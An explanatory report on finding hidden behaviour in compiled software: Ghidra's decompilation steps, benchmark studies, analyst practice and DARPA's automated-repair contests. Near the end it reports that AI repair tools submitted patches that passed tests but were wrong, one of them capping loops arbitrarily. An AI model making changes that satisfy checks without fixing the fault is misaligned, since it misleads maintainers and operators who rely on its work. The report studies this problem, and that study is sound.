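Some measures take effect only once the software is running. Monitoring tools watch a program and try to block harmful actions, but recognising those actions is hard. Antivirus tools mostly look for patterns from earlier attacks, so a new attack can get past them. The Orion backdoor lay dormant for 12 to 14 days after installation, then searched for analysis tools, tried to disable them and disguised its activity as normal traffic. Afterwards SolarWinds scanned its other products for markers of the same attack and found none, but this did not rule out a different backdoor.

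Someone also has to be able to act on the alarm. An office can disconnect a computer that starts copying files to a stranger. But Ghormley and colleagues see "no good options" if the misbehaving software is on a missile in flight or runs a command network during a crisis.

Protective mitigations make flaws harder to exploit or less damaging. A processor can block data from being executed as instructions, an operating system can load programs at unpredictable addresses, and encryption can make stolen files useless. These mitigations work against common kinds of flaws, which violate rules that apply to nearly all software. They don't enforce a plant's rule that two valves must never be open together, because the processor treats each command as valid. The protective response can also cause trouble. An operating system can stop a program that tries to divide by zero, but if the program controls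 an aircraft, stopping it may be the failure the operator feared.

### The case for accepting the gap

Perhaps operators don't need to understand their software. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, relying on experience of its effects. Ghormley and colleagues reject the case for accepting this gap in understanding, but they present it first. They compare software failures to road accidents, some of which society tolerates because preventing them all would remove most of the value of cars. They also concede that society has so far gained enormously from software without widespread calamity.

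An operator can often limit the harm from a fault without finding it. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had related software errors, but separate hardware interlocks stopped it from overdosing patients. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The interlocks would have protected patients from a fault that baffled the people who wrote the program. A hospital can cut the Contec monitor off from the internet without knowing why it contacts a Chinese university. The F-22 pilots got home because the tankers beside them had working navigation.

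Building software better and holding manufacturers liable can also reduce risk. Newer programming languages prevent whole classes of memory errors, and a penalty like Volkswagen's gives other manufacturers a reason not to cheat. Even incomplete testing helps indirectly. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, but in 2009 he wrote that he had been "spectacularly wrong". He had come to think that tests mainly test programmers, driving out careless ones and helping the rest resist pressure to release bad code.

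These safeguards may also be cheaper than analyzing the software. The money for one expert assessment, which would soon be out of date, could pay for interlocks and network isolation at many sites, and those keep working after the software is updated.

### Why Sandia disagrees

Ghormley and colleagues at Sandia argue that past experience is a poor guide because dependence on software is growing and attackers are learning to exploit it. Therac-25 machines delivered only a tiny fraction of radiation treatments in the 1980s, whereas whole sectors now rely on software. Accidents also tend to be scattered, while an attacker can choose the worst moment and use one flaw against thousands of customers at once. A country cannot wait until the losses become unacceptable, because good analysis tools may take decades to develop. Ghormley and colleagues compare the task to cancer research, which the US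 made a national effort in 1971 and is still pursuing.

The missile is their best example, because interlocks and isolation depend on having a safe state to fall back on, and a missile in flight has none. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, and a hospital can unplug a monitor and send a nurse. Destroying the missile might protect bystanders, but the mission would still fail, so anyone who needs the missile to work has to find the fault before launch.

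Redundancy has limits too. Identical copies of a program share its faults, which is presumably why six F-22s failed on the same flight. Using versions written by separate teams helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

This reply is convincing for weapons and other systems that cannot stop safely, but weaker for the many systems that can. Ghormley and colleagues accept that not every system deserves the same rigour, but they don't compare what an operator would gain from spending the same sum on analysis and on isolation. They cite an estimate that poor software costs the US $2.4 trillion a year. According to CISA and its partners, that total includes the costs of replacing old systems and of failed development projects, which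 analysing finished programs would do little to reduce. Ghormley and colleagues acknowledge that a national analysis programme could use considerable resources for an uncertain benefit.

Analysis, like testing, can seldom prove that a behaviour is absent, as the organisers of the 2023 workshop conceded. But it is a better way to search for hidden behaviour, because an analyst does not have to guess the conditions that trigger it. Volkswagen's check on the steering wheel was in the code however anyone drove the car, so an analyst could have found it there. Whether the better search is worth the effort depends heavily on how long it takes an analyst to read a binary.

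## How does the NSA's decompiler recover a program from machine code?

Most analysts start by running a decompiler rather than reading raw machine code. One of the most widely used is Ghidra, which the NSA's Research Directorate developed and the agency released for free in March 2019.

### Where Ghidra came from

The public learned of Ghidra in March 2017, when WikiLeaks published CIA documents that mentioned it. The tool's version history begins with a proof of concept in 2003, and a decompiler followed in 2006. Some comments in the source code are dated as early as 1999, so the project may be older. The NSA published the source code a month after releasing the program, so outsiders can correct and extend it.

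Before 2019, anyone who wanted an equivalent decompiler had to buy a commercial licence, according to Botmonster Tech's *Ghidra is the NSA tool that reads compiled software* (2026). Hex-Rays, which makes the leading commercial tool, IDA Pro, still charges $8,599 a year for the plan that includes all its decompilers. That is a trivial expense for a defence ministry but a significant one for a student or a small water company. Ghidra's release therefore probably did more to help more people examine binaries than to improve governments' existing abilities.

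Ghidra's *Frequently asked questions* lists support for the Intel and ARM processors in modern computers and phones, PowerPC and MIPS chips, and 1970s designs such as the Z80 and 6502. The old chips matter to operators whose equipment still contains them. Users can add another processor by writing a specification for it. Several people can work on one binary together, and Ghidra can run unattended, which is how AI agents operate it. The current version, 12.2, came out in October 2026.

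The NSA says in *Ghidra*, the overview that accompanies the program, that it built the tool to solve problems of scale and teamwork on complex projects. It says it has used Ghidra to analyse malicious code and to help its analysts understand potential vulnerabilities "in networks and systems", but doesn't specify whose. One can reasonably infer that the NSA also uses it to find flaws it can exploit, or to examine old government software, but the overview mentions neither. Most of the public evidence on how well the decompiler works comes from universities.

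### From bytes to instructions

The following C function, invented for illustration, opens a valve if the pressure is above 80. It also opens the valve whenever the year is 2031, a condition that might be a leftover test or sabotage.

```c
void check_valve(int pressure, int year)
{
    if (pressure > 80 || year == 2031)
        open_valve();
}
```

A compiler for an Intel-type processor could turn it into the nineteen bytes below (some housekeeping instructions are omitted). The numbers are hexadecimal (base 16), so 0x50 is 80 and 0x7ef is 2031. EDI and ESI are registers, small stores inside the processor, and here they hold the function's two inputs.

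| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 401180 | 83 FF 50 | CMP EDI, 0x50 | Compare the first input with 80 |
| 401183 | 7F 08 | JG 40118D | If it is greater, jump to the call |
| 401185 | 81 FE EF 07 00 00 | CMP ESI, 0x7ef | Compare the second input with 2031 |
| 40118B | 75 05 | JNE 401192 | If they differ, skip the call |
| 40118D | E8 AE FF FF FF | CALL 401140 | Run the function at 401140 |
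| 401192 | C3 | RET | Return |

To recover this table from a file, Ghidra must first separate code from data. The file's header usually marks which regions hold code and where execution begins. However, compilers sometimes place tables of data among the instructions, and firmware may have no header. From a known starting address, Ghidra decodes one instruction, notes where execution could go next and adds any new addresses to a list. It repeats this for each address on the list until none are left.

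The starting address must be exact, because Intel instructions vary in length and almost any bytes decode to some instruction. If decoding starts one byte late, at FF, the three bytes from there form a valid instruction to call a function whose address is stored in memory. Two more nonsensical ones follow before the decoding happens to line up with the real instructions again at E8. Neither comparison appears in the misaligned version.

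### P-code

Each processor family has its own instructions, and a tool that analysed them directly would need separate methods for every family. Ghidra instead translates them all into one intermediate language called P-code. Ghidra's *P-Code Reference Manual* (2023) defines about sixty basic operations, such as adding two integers or jumping if a condition holds. Each input to an operation is a run of bytes at some location, with no type of its own. The same four bytes are treated as an integer in an integer operation and as a floating-point number in a floating-point operation.

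P-code makes explicit everything that a machine instruction does implicitly. CMP subtracts one number from the other, discards the answer and records several one-bit facts about it, called flags. JG then combines three of these flags to decide whether the first number was greater. Slightly simplified, the first two instructions of the valve function become:

```
OVERFLOW = INT_SBORROW  EDI, 0x50
DIFF     = INT_SUB      EDI, 0x50
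NEGATIVE = INT_SLESS    DIFF, 0
ZERO     = INT_EQUAL    DIFF, 0
NOTZERO  = BOOL_NEGATE  ZERO
AGREE    = INT_EQUAL    OVERFLOW, NEGATIVE
GREATER  = BOOL_AND     NOTZERO, AGREE
           CBRANCH      0x40118d, GREATER
```

INT_SBORROW tests whether the subtraction's result was too large for the register, and CBRANCH is the conditional jump. The programmer's `pressure > 80` now takes eight operations, so most of the decompiler's remaining work is shortening the code again.

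People write the translation rules for each processor, and they make mistakes. The notes for version 12.1, released in May 2026, mention a "myriad" of fixes to processor specifications and the addition of missing ARM and Intel instructions. If the specification for an instruction is wrong, every later step will analyse a different program from the one in the binary.

### Recovering the logic

According to Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine*, Ghidra next groups the P-code into basic blocks and builds a control-flow graph, a map of which block can follow which. The valve function has four blocks, one for each of the two comparisons, one for the call and one for the return.

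The decompiler then repeats a set of simplifications, because each one can expose another. It gives every new value its own name, even where the program reuses a register, so that it can trace any use of a value back to where it was set (data-flow analysis). It deletes operations whose results are never used, including those that compute several flags for CMP that JG doesn't use. It also applies a long list of rewriting rules, each replacing a pattern with a simpler equivalent. In the valve function, such rules reduce the seven operations before the jump to one test of whether 80 is less than EDI.

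Other rules reverse tricks that compilers use for speed. Division is slow, so to divide a 32-bit number by 10, a compiler may multiply it by 3,435,973,837 and discard the lowest 35 bits of the product. Ghidra can recognise such patterns and display an ordinary division instead.

During the same process, Ghidra infers types from how the program uses each value. The program tests the first input with JG, which is for numbers that can be negative, rather than JA, which is for numbers that can't, so that input must be a signed integer. The program tests the second input only for equality, which works the same way for signed and unsigned numbers, so Ghidra has to guess which it is.

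Finally, the decompiler rebuilds structures such as loops and if-statements. Two tests that lead to the same call match the pattern for "or". It works out the function's inputs from the registers that this type of system uses to pass them, and invents names wherever the file doesn't supply any. The result looks like this:

```c
void FUN_00401180(int param_1, int param_2)
{
  if ((0x50 < param_1) || (param_2 == 0x7ef)) {
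    FUN_00401140();
  }
  return;
}
```

The decompiler has recovered all the logic, but its output doesn't show that one number is a pressure and the other a year. A function that checked for part number 2031 could compile to the same nineteen bytes.

An analyst can often recover the meaning from elsewhere in the program. Tracing `param_2` back through the function's callers may lead to a library routine that reads the clock. The names of such routines often survive even in a stripped binary, because the operating system uses them to connect the program to the library. Tracing `FUN_00401140` forwards may lead to the command that moves the valve. The analyst can then rename both, and Ghidra will use the new names throughout. This is enough to answer the mission question about dates, but not to explain why anyone chose 2031.

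### What makes recovery hard

Both jumps in the valve function have fixed destinations. In an indirect jump, the program calculates the destination as it runs, often by looking it up in a table. Compilers use such tables when a program chooses among many cases, and programmers can also store a function's address and use it to call the function later. If Ghidra can't work out which addresses are possible, it may miss some code or find a function that appears to have no callers, and an analyst tracing backwards from `open_valve` would then get stuck.

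Optimisation can remove the number an analyst is looking for. The standard C library counts years from 1900, so a programmer normally adds 1900 before comparing the result with 2031. If the addition and the comparison are in the same function, an optimising compiler can drop the addition and compare the library's figure with 131, so searching the binary for 2031 would find nothing. Compilers also copy short functions into their callers, which removes the boundary between them.

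Lost types make control software especially hard to read, because it often packs several settings together. For example, one byte can record whether each of eight valves is open, with one bit per valve. Older versions of Ghidra displayed the arithmetic that isolates a bit. Since version 12.1, the decompiler can display a named field instead if it has a description of the record from debugging data or the analyst.

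Some programmers obfuscate their code, which means they deliberately make it hard to analyze. An obfuscator can insert thousands of branches that never run. For example, a branch might run only if x(x + 1) is odd, but that product is even for every whole number x. A decompiler without a rule for this will display the branch as if it could run. An obfuscator can also break a function into fragments and route them all through one central switch. Some programs keep their real code encrypted until they run, leaving static analysis with little more than the decryption routine.

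Because of such problems, the output is best treated as a draft. Ghidra's training course, *Improving Disassembly and Decompilation*, teaches analysts to recognise and correct the tool's wrong assumptions.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is that no procedure can answer, for every program, a question about behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, if a tool could always tell whether a program will ever open the valve, someone could give it a program that performs a calculation without opening the valve, and then opens it. The valve opens only if the calculation finishes, so the tool's answer would also reveal whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so the tool can't exist.

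(Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but usually far too many to check.)

The imagined tool has to handle every program and always give a definite answer. Practical tools drop one of these requirements. Many stop without an answer when a program is too hard. The valve function has no loops, so the two comparisons are enough to work out when it calls `open_valve`.

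Other tools use abstract interpretation, which can raise false alarms because it tracks a range certain to contain a value instead of calculating the value exactly. If every caller of the valve function takes a two-digit year and adds 2000, the range is 2000 to 2099. That includes 2031, so the tool must warn that the year could open the valve. If an earlier check rejects any year after 2030, the range excludes 2031 and the tool has proved that the condition can never be met. The proof depends on having found every caller and translated the instructions correctly.

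Version 12.0 of Ghidra (2025) added a form of abstract interpretation and an experimental symbolic emulator. Symbolic execution runs code with unknowns in place of numbers and uses a solver to find which values would make the program reach a chosen point. The program reaches the call to `open_valve` if the pressure is above 80 or the year is 2031. Random testing would be unlikely to find the second condition.

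### How good is the decompiled code?

Researchers judge decompiled code by whether it compiles again, whether it then behaves like the original, and whether a person can understand it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*. They wrote 240 small test functions, compiled them in various ways into 640 binaries, and ran five decompilers on them. They then gave AI language models up to 50 rounds to repair each result so that it would compile.

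After one of these models repaired the decompiler output, Ghidra's yielded a working binary in 470 cases and IDA Pro's in 445. Only 5 of Ghidra's 470 binaries printed exactly the same results as the original, and another 102 matched in part. For IDA Pro, 15 matched exactly and 117 in part.

These results make the decompilers look worse than they are. Each binary contained at least a dozen test functions, and an error in any of them ruled out an exact match. Where Liu and colleagues could compare individual functions, the inputs and outputs matched for 69 per cent of Ghidra's and 83 per cent of IDA Pro's. Some errors may also have come from the AI repairs. However, *DecompileBench* (2025) criticises tests that check only outputs, because they miss error handling and changes to memory, which security analysts need to follow.

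One test function, which checks in turn whether five numbers are positive, shows how readable output can mislead. The decompiler in angr, an academic analysis tool that DARPA helped to fund, produced a tidy chain of conditions but treated the numbers as unsigned, so its version gave wrong answers for negative inputs. Ghidra's version was awkward to read but correct. In the valve function, if a broken sensor reported a pressure of −1, the original code would leave the valve shut, but a decompiled version with angr's mistake would treat the same 32 bits as 4,294,967,295 and open it.

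Liu and colleagues had three language models score the readability of decompiled code against the original source. Ghidra did best at conveying what code was for, with 4 out of 10. The researchers concluded that decompilers can produce clean code but can't recover intent. The models' scores may not match how difficult people would find the code, but the conclusion fits the valve example, where the function never contained the missing information.

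#### Structure

The structuring step rebuilds loops and if-statements from jumps. When it fails, the decompiler falls back on `goto`, a C instruction to jump to a labelled line. Code with many gotos is hard to follow, so researchers tried to eliminate them. In *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) argued against eliminating all of them, since programmers write some deliberately. They traced the unwanted gotos to compiler optimisations, such as copying code so the program can skip a redundant test. About 17 per cent of unwanted gotos came from optimisations that run even when a programmer has switched optimisation off.

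Their method, SAILR, reverses those optimisations. They compared it with other methods on 7,355 functions from 26 Linux packages, measuring how many changes would turn each function's decompiled control-flow graph into the original one.

| Version of the code | Gotos | Average distance from the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original source | 1,367 | 0 |
| IDA Pro | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
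| DREAM, which removes every goto | 0 | 45.99 |

DREAM removed gotos by duplicating conditions, which took the code much further from what the programmer wrote. SAILR's output had fewer than half as many gotos as IDA Pro's, but its overall structure was no closer to the source.

By July 2026 an AI model had developed a decompiler from Ghidra's code that nearly matched IDA Pro at recovering the structure of the source. Basque (2026) reported in *Kuna* that it reproduced the structure perfectly for 44.4 per cent of functions, against 45.7 per cent for IDA Pro. Basque was reporting on his own project and noted that types and variables still needed work. Both tools gave more than half of the functions a structure that differed from the source, but those functions could still be correct, because the same behaviour can often be written in several ways.

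#### Types

In *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (2025), Soni, Dutcher and colleagues compiled ordinary C programs with debugging information, recorded the correct variable types, stripped that information from the binaries and ran the decompilers on them. They counted only variables on the stack, the memory that functions use for temporary storage. When the programs were compiled without optimisation, Ghidra found and correctly typed 6,161 of 28,564 variables, or 22 per cent, and IDA Pro 36 per cent. With optimisation, Ghidra reached 30 per cent and IDA Pro 50 per cent.

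Ghidra's low score without optimisation came mainly from missing variables altogether. It gave the right type to 70 per cent of the 8,814 it found. Optimised programs keep most variables in registers, which the test excluded, so only 3,492 stack variables remained. The scores therefore don't show that optimisation makes types easier to recover.

Some of the remaining errors could hide a security flaw. Of 535 arrays (lists of values stored side by side) in the unoptimised programs, Ghidra recovered both the element type and the length for 42. For another 189, it recovered the right element type but the wrong length. An analyst who trusts a wrong length may not notice that the program can write past the end of the array. Soni and colleagues also did not count confusing signed and unsigned numbers as an error, although that mistake would open the valve.

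### How analysts read a binary

A person has to interpret the decompiler's output because it is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 reverse engineers to retrace how they had analysed a program. They typically began with an overview, looking for clues such as text and library calls, then scanned parts that seemed relevant, and finally ran experiments to test specific ideas. They mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the third.

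Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, observed people at work rather than asking them to recall what they did. They had 33 experts and 39 novices analyse two unfamiliar binaries on a website that blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse pointer, so they could record what each person read and for how long. Experts visited fewer blocks than novices and dismissed an average of 22 per cent of them in under two seconds each. Novices kept returning to code they had already seen. Experts were more likely to follow a chain of functions downwards, while novices tended to explore sideways.

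The participants spent 272 hours on the exercises, or nearly four hours each. They had no decompiler, and the blurring slowed them down, so someone using Ghidra would probably have finished sooner. But even at one minute per function, which is rarely enough to understand one, reading a desktop program with 200,000 functions would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Experts cope by skipping most of the code. This speeds up finding something in a program more than it speeds up verifying that the program follows a rule, because a function that breaks the rule could be among those the expert dismissed in two seconds.

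Hiring more experts is difficult because, according to Mantovani and colleagues, the world has too few for the amount of software being released. Dividing the work among them is also difficult. The experienced reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses, organising results and reporting findings. They worked under severe time pressure, often on isolated networks where they could share few files. Analysts may therefore never pass on much of what they learn about a binary.

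Ghidra's shared projects help with this, because colleagues can see the names and comments others have added to the code. When the vendor releases an update, Ghidra can also match functions between the two versions and copy the names and comments to the new one. An analyst still has to work out what the changed functions do and whether they alter the behaviour of the unchanged ones.

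## What did DARPA's programmes on existing software achieve?

Ghidra gives analysts a readable draft of a program, but they must still find the code that matters, work out what it does and repair any faults. DARPA has spent more than a decade paying companies and universities to automate these jobs. It typically poses a research question, funds several teams for a few years and tests their tools on prepared problems. These eight programmes dealt with existing software.

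| Programme | What DARPA wanted to know | What the teams worked on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VET | Can a buyer check that an off-the-shelf device has no hidden malicious functions? | Finished devices and their firmware |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Can a machine find and patch flaws with no human help? | Binaries written for the contest |
| CHESS | Can people and machines together find flaws faster than experts alone? | Source code and binaries |
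| Assured Micropatching (AMP) | Can engineers repair a binary without its source and prove that nothing else changed? | Binaries of embedded systems |
| ReMath | Can AI recover the equations that a controller's code carries out? | Binaries of control software |
| V-SPELLS | Can developers replace an old program piece by piece? | Source code |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Can AI systems find and patch flaws in widely used software? | Source code |
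| TRACTOR | Can a tool translate C into Rust, a safer language? | Source code |

Three of the eight started from source code, which the operator of a vendor's binary doesn't have.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines, in 2013. At the qualifying event in June 2015, each team's system had 24 hours to work on 131 deliberately flawed programs. In *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the security company Trail of Bits reports that its system found flaws in 65 of them and rewrote 94, but came ninth and missed the final by two places. The second figure can be higher because a system can add general protections to a program without finding its flaw.

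The leading systems combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Suppose a controller accepts a message only if the first four bytes match a fixed code. It then copies the rest into a 64-byte area of memory without checking the length given in the message. If the rest is longer than 64 bytes, it overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

A fuzzer that picks the first four bytes at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the code, and running that many tests at 10,000 a second would take five days. Symbolic execution splits the run into two copies at the comparison, one assuming that the bytes match and the other that they don't. Its solver then quickly finds a message that makes the bytes match. But every later comparison can double the number of copies, so thirty in a row can produce a billion.

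The two techniques make up for each other's weaknesses. The fuzzer runs until it stops reaching new code, and the solver produces a message that gets past whatever is blocking it. The fuzzer then makes thousands of small changes to that message and soon tries a length that is too large, which crashes the program. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* describes how the eventual winner, Mayhem, used symbolic execution to search for flaws deep inside programs.

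Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each had to protect its own copies of the programs, keep them working and prove flaws in its rivals' copies. The contest lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Six of the seven systems patched a flaw modelled on the one behind SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the programme's manager called the outcome "clear proof of principle" for cyber defence at machine speed.

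The scores are less impressive. For each program in each round, a system earned 100 points multiplied by three factors: how well the program still worked (0 to 1), whether it resisted attack (1 or 2) and whether the system had proved a flaw in its rivals' copies (1 to 2). In *The Only Winning Move* (2016), the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll used DARPA's data to calculate what a system would have scored by doing nothing.

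| System | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Highest possible score | 568,800 |
| Mayhem (first) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (third) | 254,452 |

A system that did nothing would have won the third prize of $750,000. The estimate of its score may be somewhat too high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked on unpatched ones. Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. Doing nothing scored well because patches often broke programs or slowed them down, and because attacks were rare. fuzyll's totals imply that some system had a working attack in only 259 of the 1,422 combinations of program and round. fuzyll thought the rules were sound and that the scores reflected how hard the problem was.

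DARPA had also made the problem much easier than a real one. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest, which offered only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. None of the seven opened a file or read a clock, so an operator's questions about behaviour tied to dates could not arise. The contest did show that machines could find and repair some flaws in unfamiliar binaries without human help. ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, turned that system into a commercial testing product, and researchers still use angr, the analysis tool inside Mechanical Phish.

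### Assured Micropatching

When a vendor has lost the source code or the original compiler, engineers have to repair the binary by hand. According to DARPA (2019), they work out its structure, write and insert the patch, then analyse and test the result, with little assurance that the system will still work as intended. Microsoft apparently edited Equation Editor by hand in this way in 2017. DARPA's *AMP* aimed to change as few bytes as possible and prove that the rest of the program behaves as before.

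The valve function from the previous section shows why a small change helps. It opens a valve if the pressure is above 80 or the year is 2031. An engineer can remove the second condition by changing one byte. If the year is not 2031, the instruction 75 05 skips the call that opens the valve. Changing 75 to EB makes the processor skip the call whatever the year. The pressure test still works, because it comes earlier and jumps straight to the call if the pressure is above 80.

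The engineer then has to prove that the old and new versions behave identically, except when the pressure is 80 or less and the year is 2031. This is far easier than working out everything the program can do, because the engineer can ignore unchanged code that receives the same values in both versions.

Most repairs need more room than this. If the engineer also wants the function to raise an alarm, the new instructions won't fit in its nineteen bytes. They have to go elsewhere in the file, with a jump to them and another back, and they must not overwrite any register the program is still using. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes VIBES, a tool that takes a patch written as source code and uses a constraint solver to fit it into the binary. VIBES then uses formal verification to prove that the patch made only the intended change, and a certifying authority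 can check this proof. The extra instructions also take time to run, so for an engine controller, a proof about outputs alone would not show that it still meets its deadlines.

Other teams built tools for earlier steps in the repair. A speaker at a 2023 hackers' conference presented a Ghidra add-on that finds where the original modules of a firmware file begin and end (ShmooCon, *It Must Be Nice to Have Washington on Your Side*, 2023). IRENE, also built on Ghidra, helps an engineer confine a patch to a small region. PATE, from the company Galois, checks a patch's effects.

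The public evidence that the programmes' tools work comes mainly from demonstrations. AIS's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software* describes an event at which participants used the tools to patch simulated flaws in NASA rovers, satellites and Cummins engine controllers. The equipment was realistic, but the organisers chose the flaws.

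DARPA wrote in its original goals that the time needed to test and deploy a patched system "should be reduced from months to days". Its summary of the finished work, *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025), has nearly the same sentence with "is" in place of "should be", but gives no measurements to support the change. The summary lists Cummins, two NASA centres, an Army vehicle centre and an energy laboratory as partners, but doesn't report that any of them has patched a system in service.

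Even if the tools work as well as DARPA claims, they can fix only flaws that someone has already found. A perfect micropatch preserves all the program's other behaviour, including any undiscovered backdoor.

### ReMath

A controller that keeps a turbine at a steady speed carries out a few lines of mathematics. A control engineer could check them if they were written as equations, but in the binary they are scattered across loads, comparisons and memory addresses. DARPA's *ReMath* describes recovering them as fully manual work for highly specialised experts. This short exploratory programme was meant to find out whether the kind of AI that translates between human languages could translate code into equations.

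GrammaTech (2021) announced that it had won a contract, and it later developed a prototype called Bin2Math. DOT&E's *ReMath* (2023) shows that the Pentagon's weapons-testing office was following the programme two years later. Neither DARPA's description nor these accounts give results, so published research on the same problem is the best guide to what is feasible.

In *PERFUME*, Weideman, Felkner and colleagues took the approach DARPA had in mind. Their tool uses symbolic execution to express a function's output in terms of its inputs. For a small function with inputs a and b, this produces a long formula about 32-bit and 64-bit strings, which the tool reduces to "if a < b then 1 + a, otherwise 2 + b". It uses a neural translation model for harder formulas. But the tool assumes that a function receives all its data directly, whereas control software usually keeps settings and earlier readings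 in memory.

*REMaQE* (Udeshi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction and replaced the neural model with ordinary algebra. The researchers generated 3,137 random equations and compiled each in eight ways, producing 25,096 binaries. Their tool recovered a correct equation from every binary, in under half a second on average. Automatic checks confirmed all but six, which the researchers verified by hand.

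They also found a real error in tmon, a Linux tool that controls a computer's temperature. Its controller reacts partly to whether the temperature is rising faster or slower than before, which it works out from the last three readings:

x(now) − 2·x(previous) + x(one before that)

If the readings are 70, 72 and 74, the temperature is rising steadily and the result should be 74 − 144 + 70 = 0. But the programmer updated the two stored readings in the wrong order, so both always held the same value. The controller therefore calculates 74 − 144 + 72 = 2 and treats a steady rise as an accelerating one. The recovered equations showed that the two stored values were identical. Ghidra's output also contained the error, as two adjacent lines that copied the same number to two unnamed addresses, but few readers would have noticed it.

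An equation is a nearly complete answer to some mission questions. An operator who asks which sensors determine an actuator's action can find them among the equation's variables. When Udeshi and colleagues analysed an industrial controller, their tool listed eight inputs, but one appeared in none of the equations and so had no effect on the recovered outputs.

However, the perfect score came from easy material. The random equations had one or two inputs and at most 15 elements. An analyst has to find the right function before using the tool, and the tool doesn't handle deliberately obfuscated code, recursion or calls through stored addresses. The researchers left better handling of loops and large tables of numbers to future work. These results show that a machine can solve simple cases of the problem, but they leave open DARPA's question about neural translation.

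### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to contests between automated systems in 2023, this time with language models and real open-source software. Organisers planted flaws in programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. DARPA (2024) reported that the competing systems found 22 planted flaws in the semifinal and patched 15. Seven teams went on to the final in 2025, where their systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

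DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems between them found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Those 43 are 68 per cent of all the planted flaws, although DARPA in one place gives 68 per cent as the share of found flaws that were patched, which would be 80 per cent. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reported 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

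Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had competed, studied every finalist's code and the organisers' records. They also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws, in three runs of up to six hours each, to see how many it could find without AI.

| Planted flaws | C programs | Java programs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the competing systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
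| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The fuzzer was pointed at the right part of each program, which gave it an advantage, but its results still suggest that more than half the flaws did not require AI. The other 22 are better evidence of progress since 2016. Some could be reached only with input that random changes rarely produce, such as a valid PDF structure or text in a particular encoding, and language models could work out the necessary input from the source code. For 15 of the 22, the systems were told which recent change to the code to examine.

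Reliability mattered more than sophistication, as it had in 2016. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept working while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

#### What a patch cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task meant any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking such items. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. That is far more than the number of flaws, presumably because several teams often succeeded on the same flaw.

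An operator would care more about the cost of each repaired flaw. Team Atlanta used about $103,000 of its budget and submitted 34 correct bundles that included a working patch, or roughly $3,000 per bundle. This is still cheap compared with an expert assessment lasting months, but the $3,000 figure excludes the two years the team spent building the system and the organisers' work to prepare the software.

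#### Patches that passed the tests

A system could check its own patch by confirming that the program still compiled, passed its tests and no longer crashed on the input that had exposed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair tools and had two people review every patch that passed such checks. The reviewers found that 20 of one tool's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. Some patches stopped a program from looping forever by imposing an arbitrary limit. Another prevented an attack through file shortcuts but changed where legitimate shortcuts pointed.

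The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23 per cent to 100 per cent, and the winner's was 84 per cent. A maintainer who knows the code may catch a wrong patch, but an operator without the source would struggle to, so AMP's goal of proving what a patch leaves unchanged remains important.

#### What the systems had to start with

The competitors had the source code, the tools to build it and, for every scored task, at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs to a chosen part of the software. The organisers left five tasks unscored because those tasks had no harness. A system with the source can read the names and comments, recompile the program with checks that catch memory errors, and patch it by editing text. A system given only a stripped binary would first have to recover much of what the competitors received.

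The contest also defined a flaw narrowly. To prove one, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally in another way that a checker could detect. Breaking a plant's own safety rule, such as the one about two valves, would not count. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors, but several of these were labelled "flag", and a repair tool only had to delete them. No system produced a valid patch for a disguised backdoor in Apache POI, a library that reads Office files.

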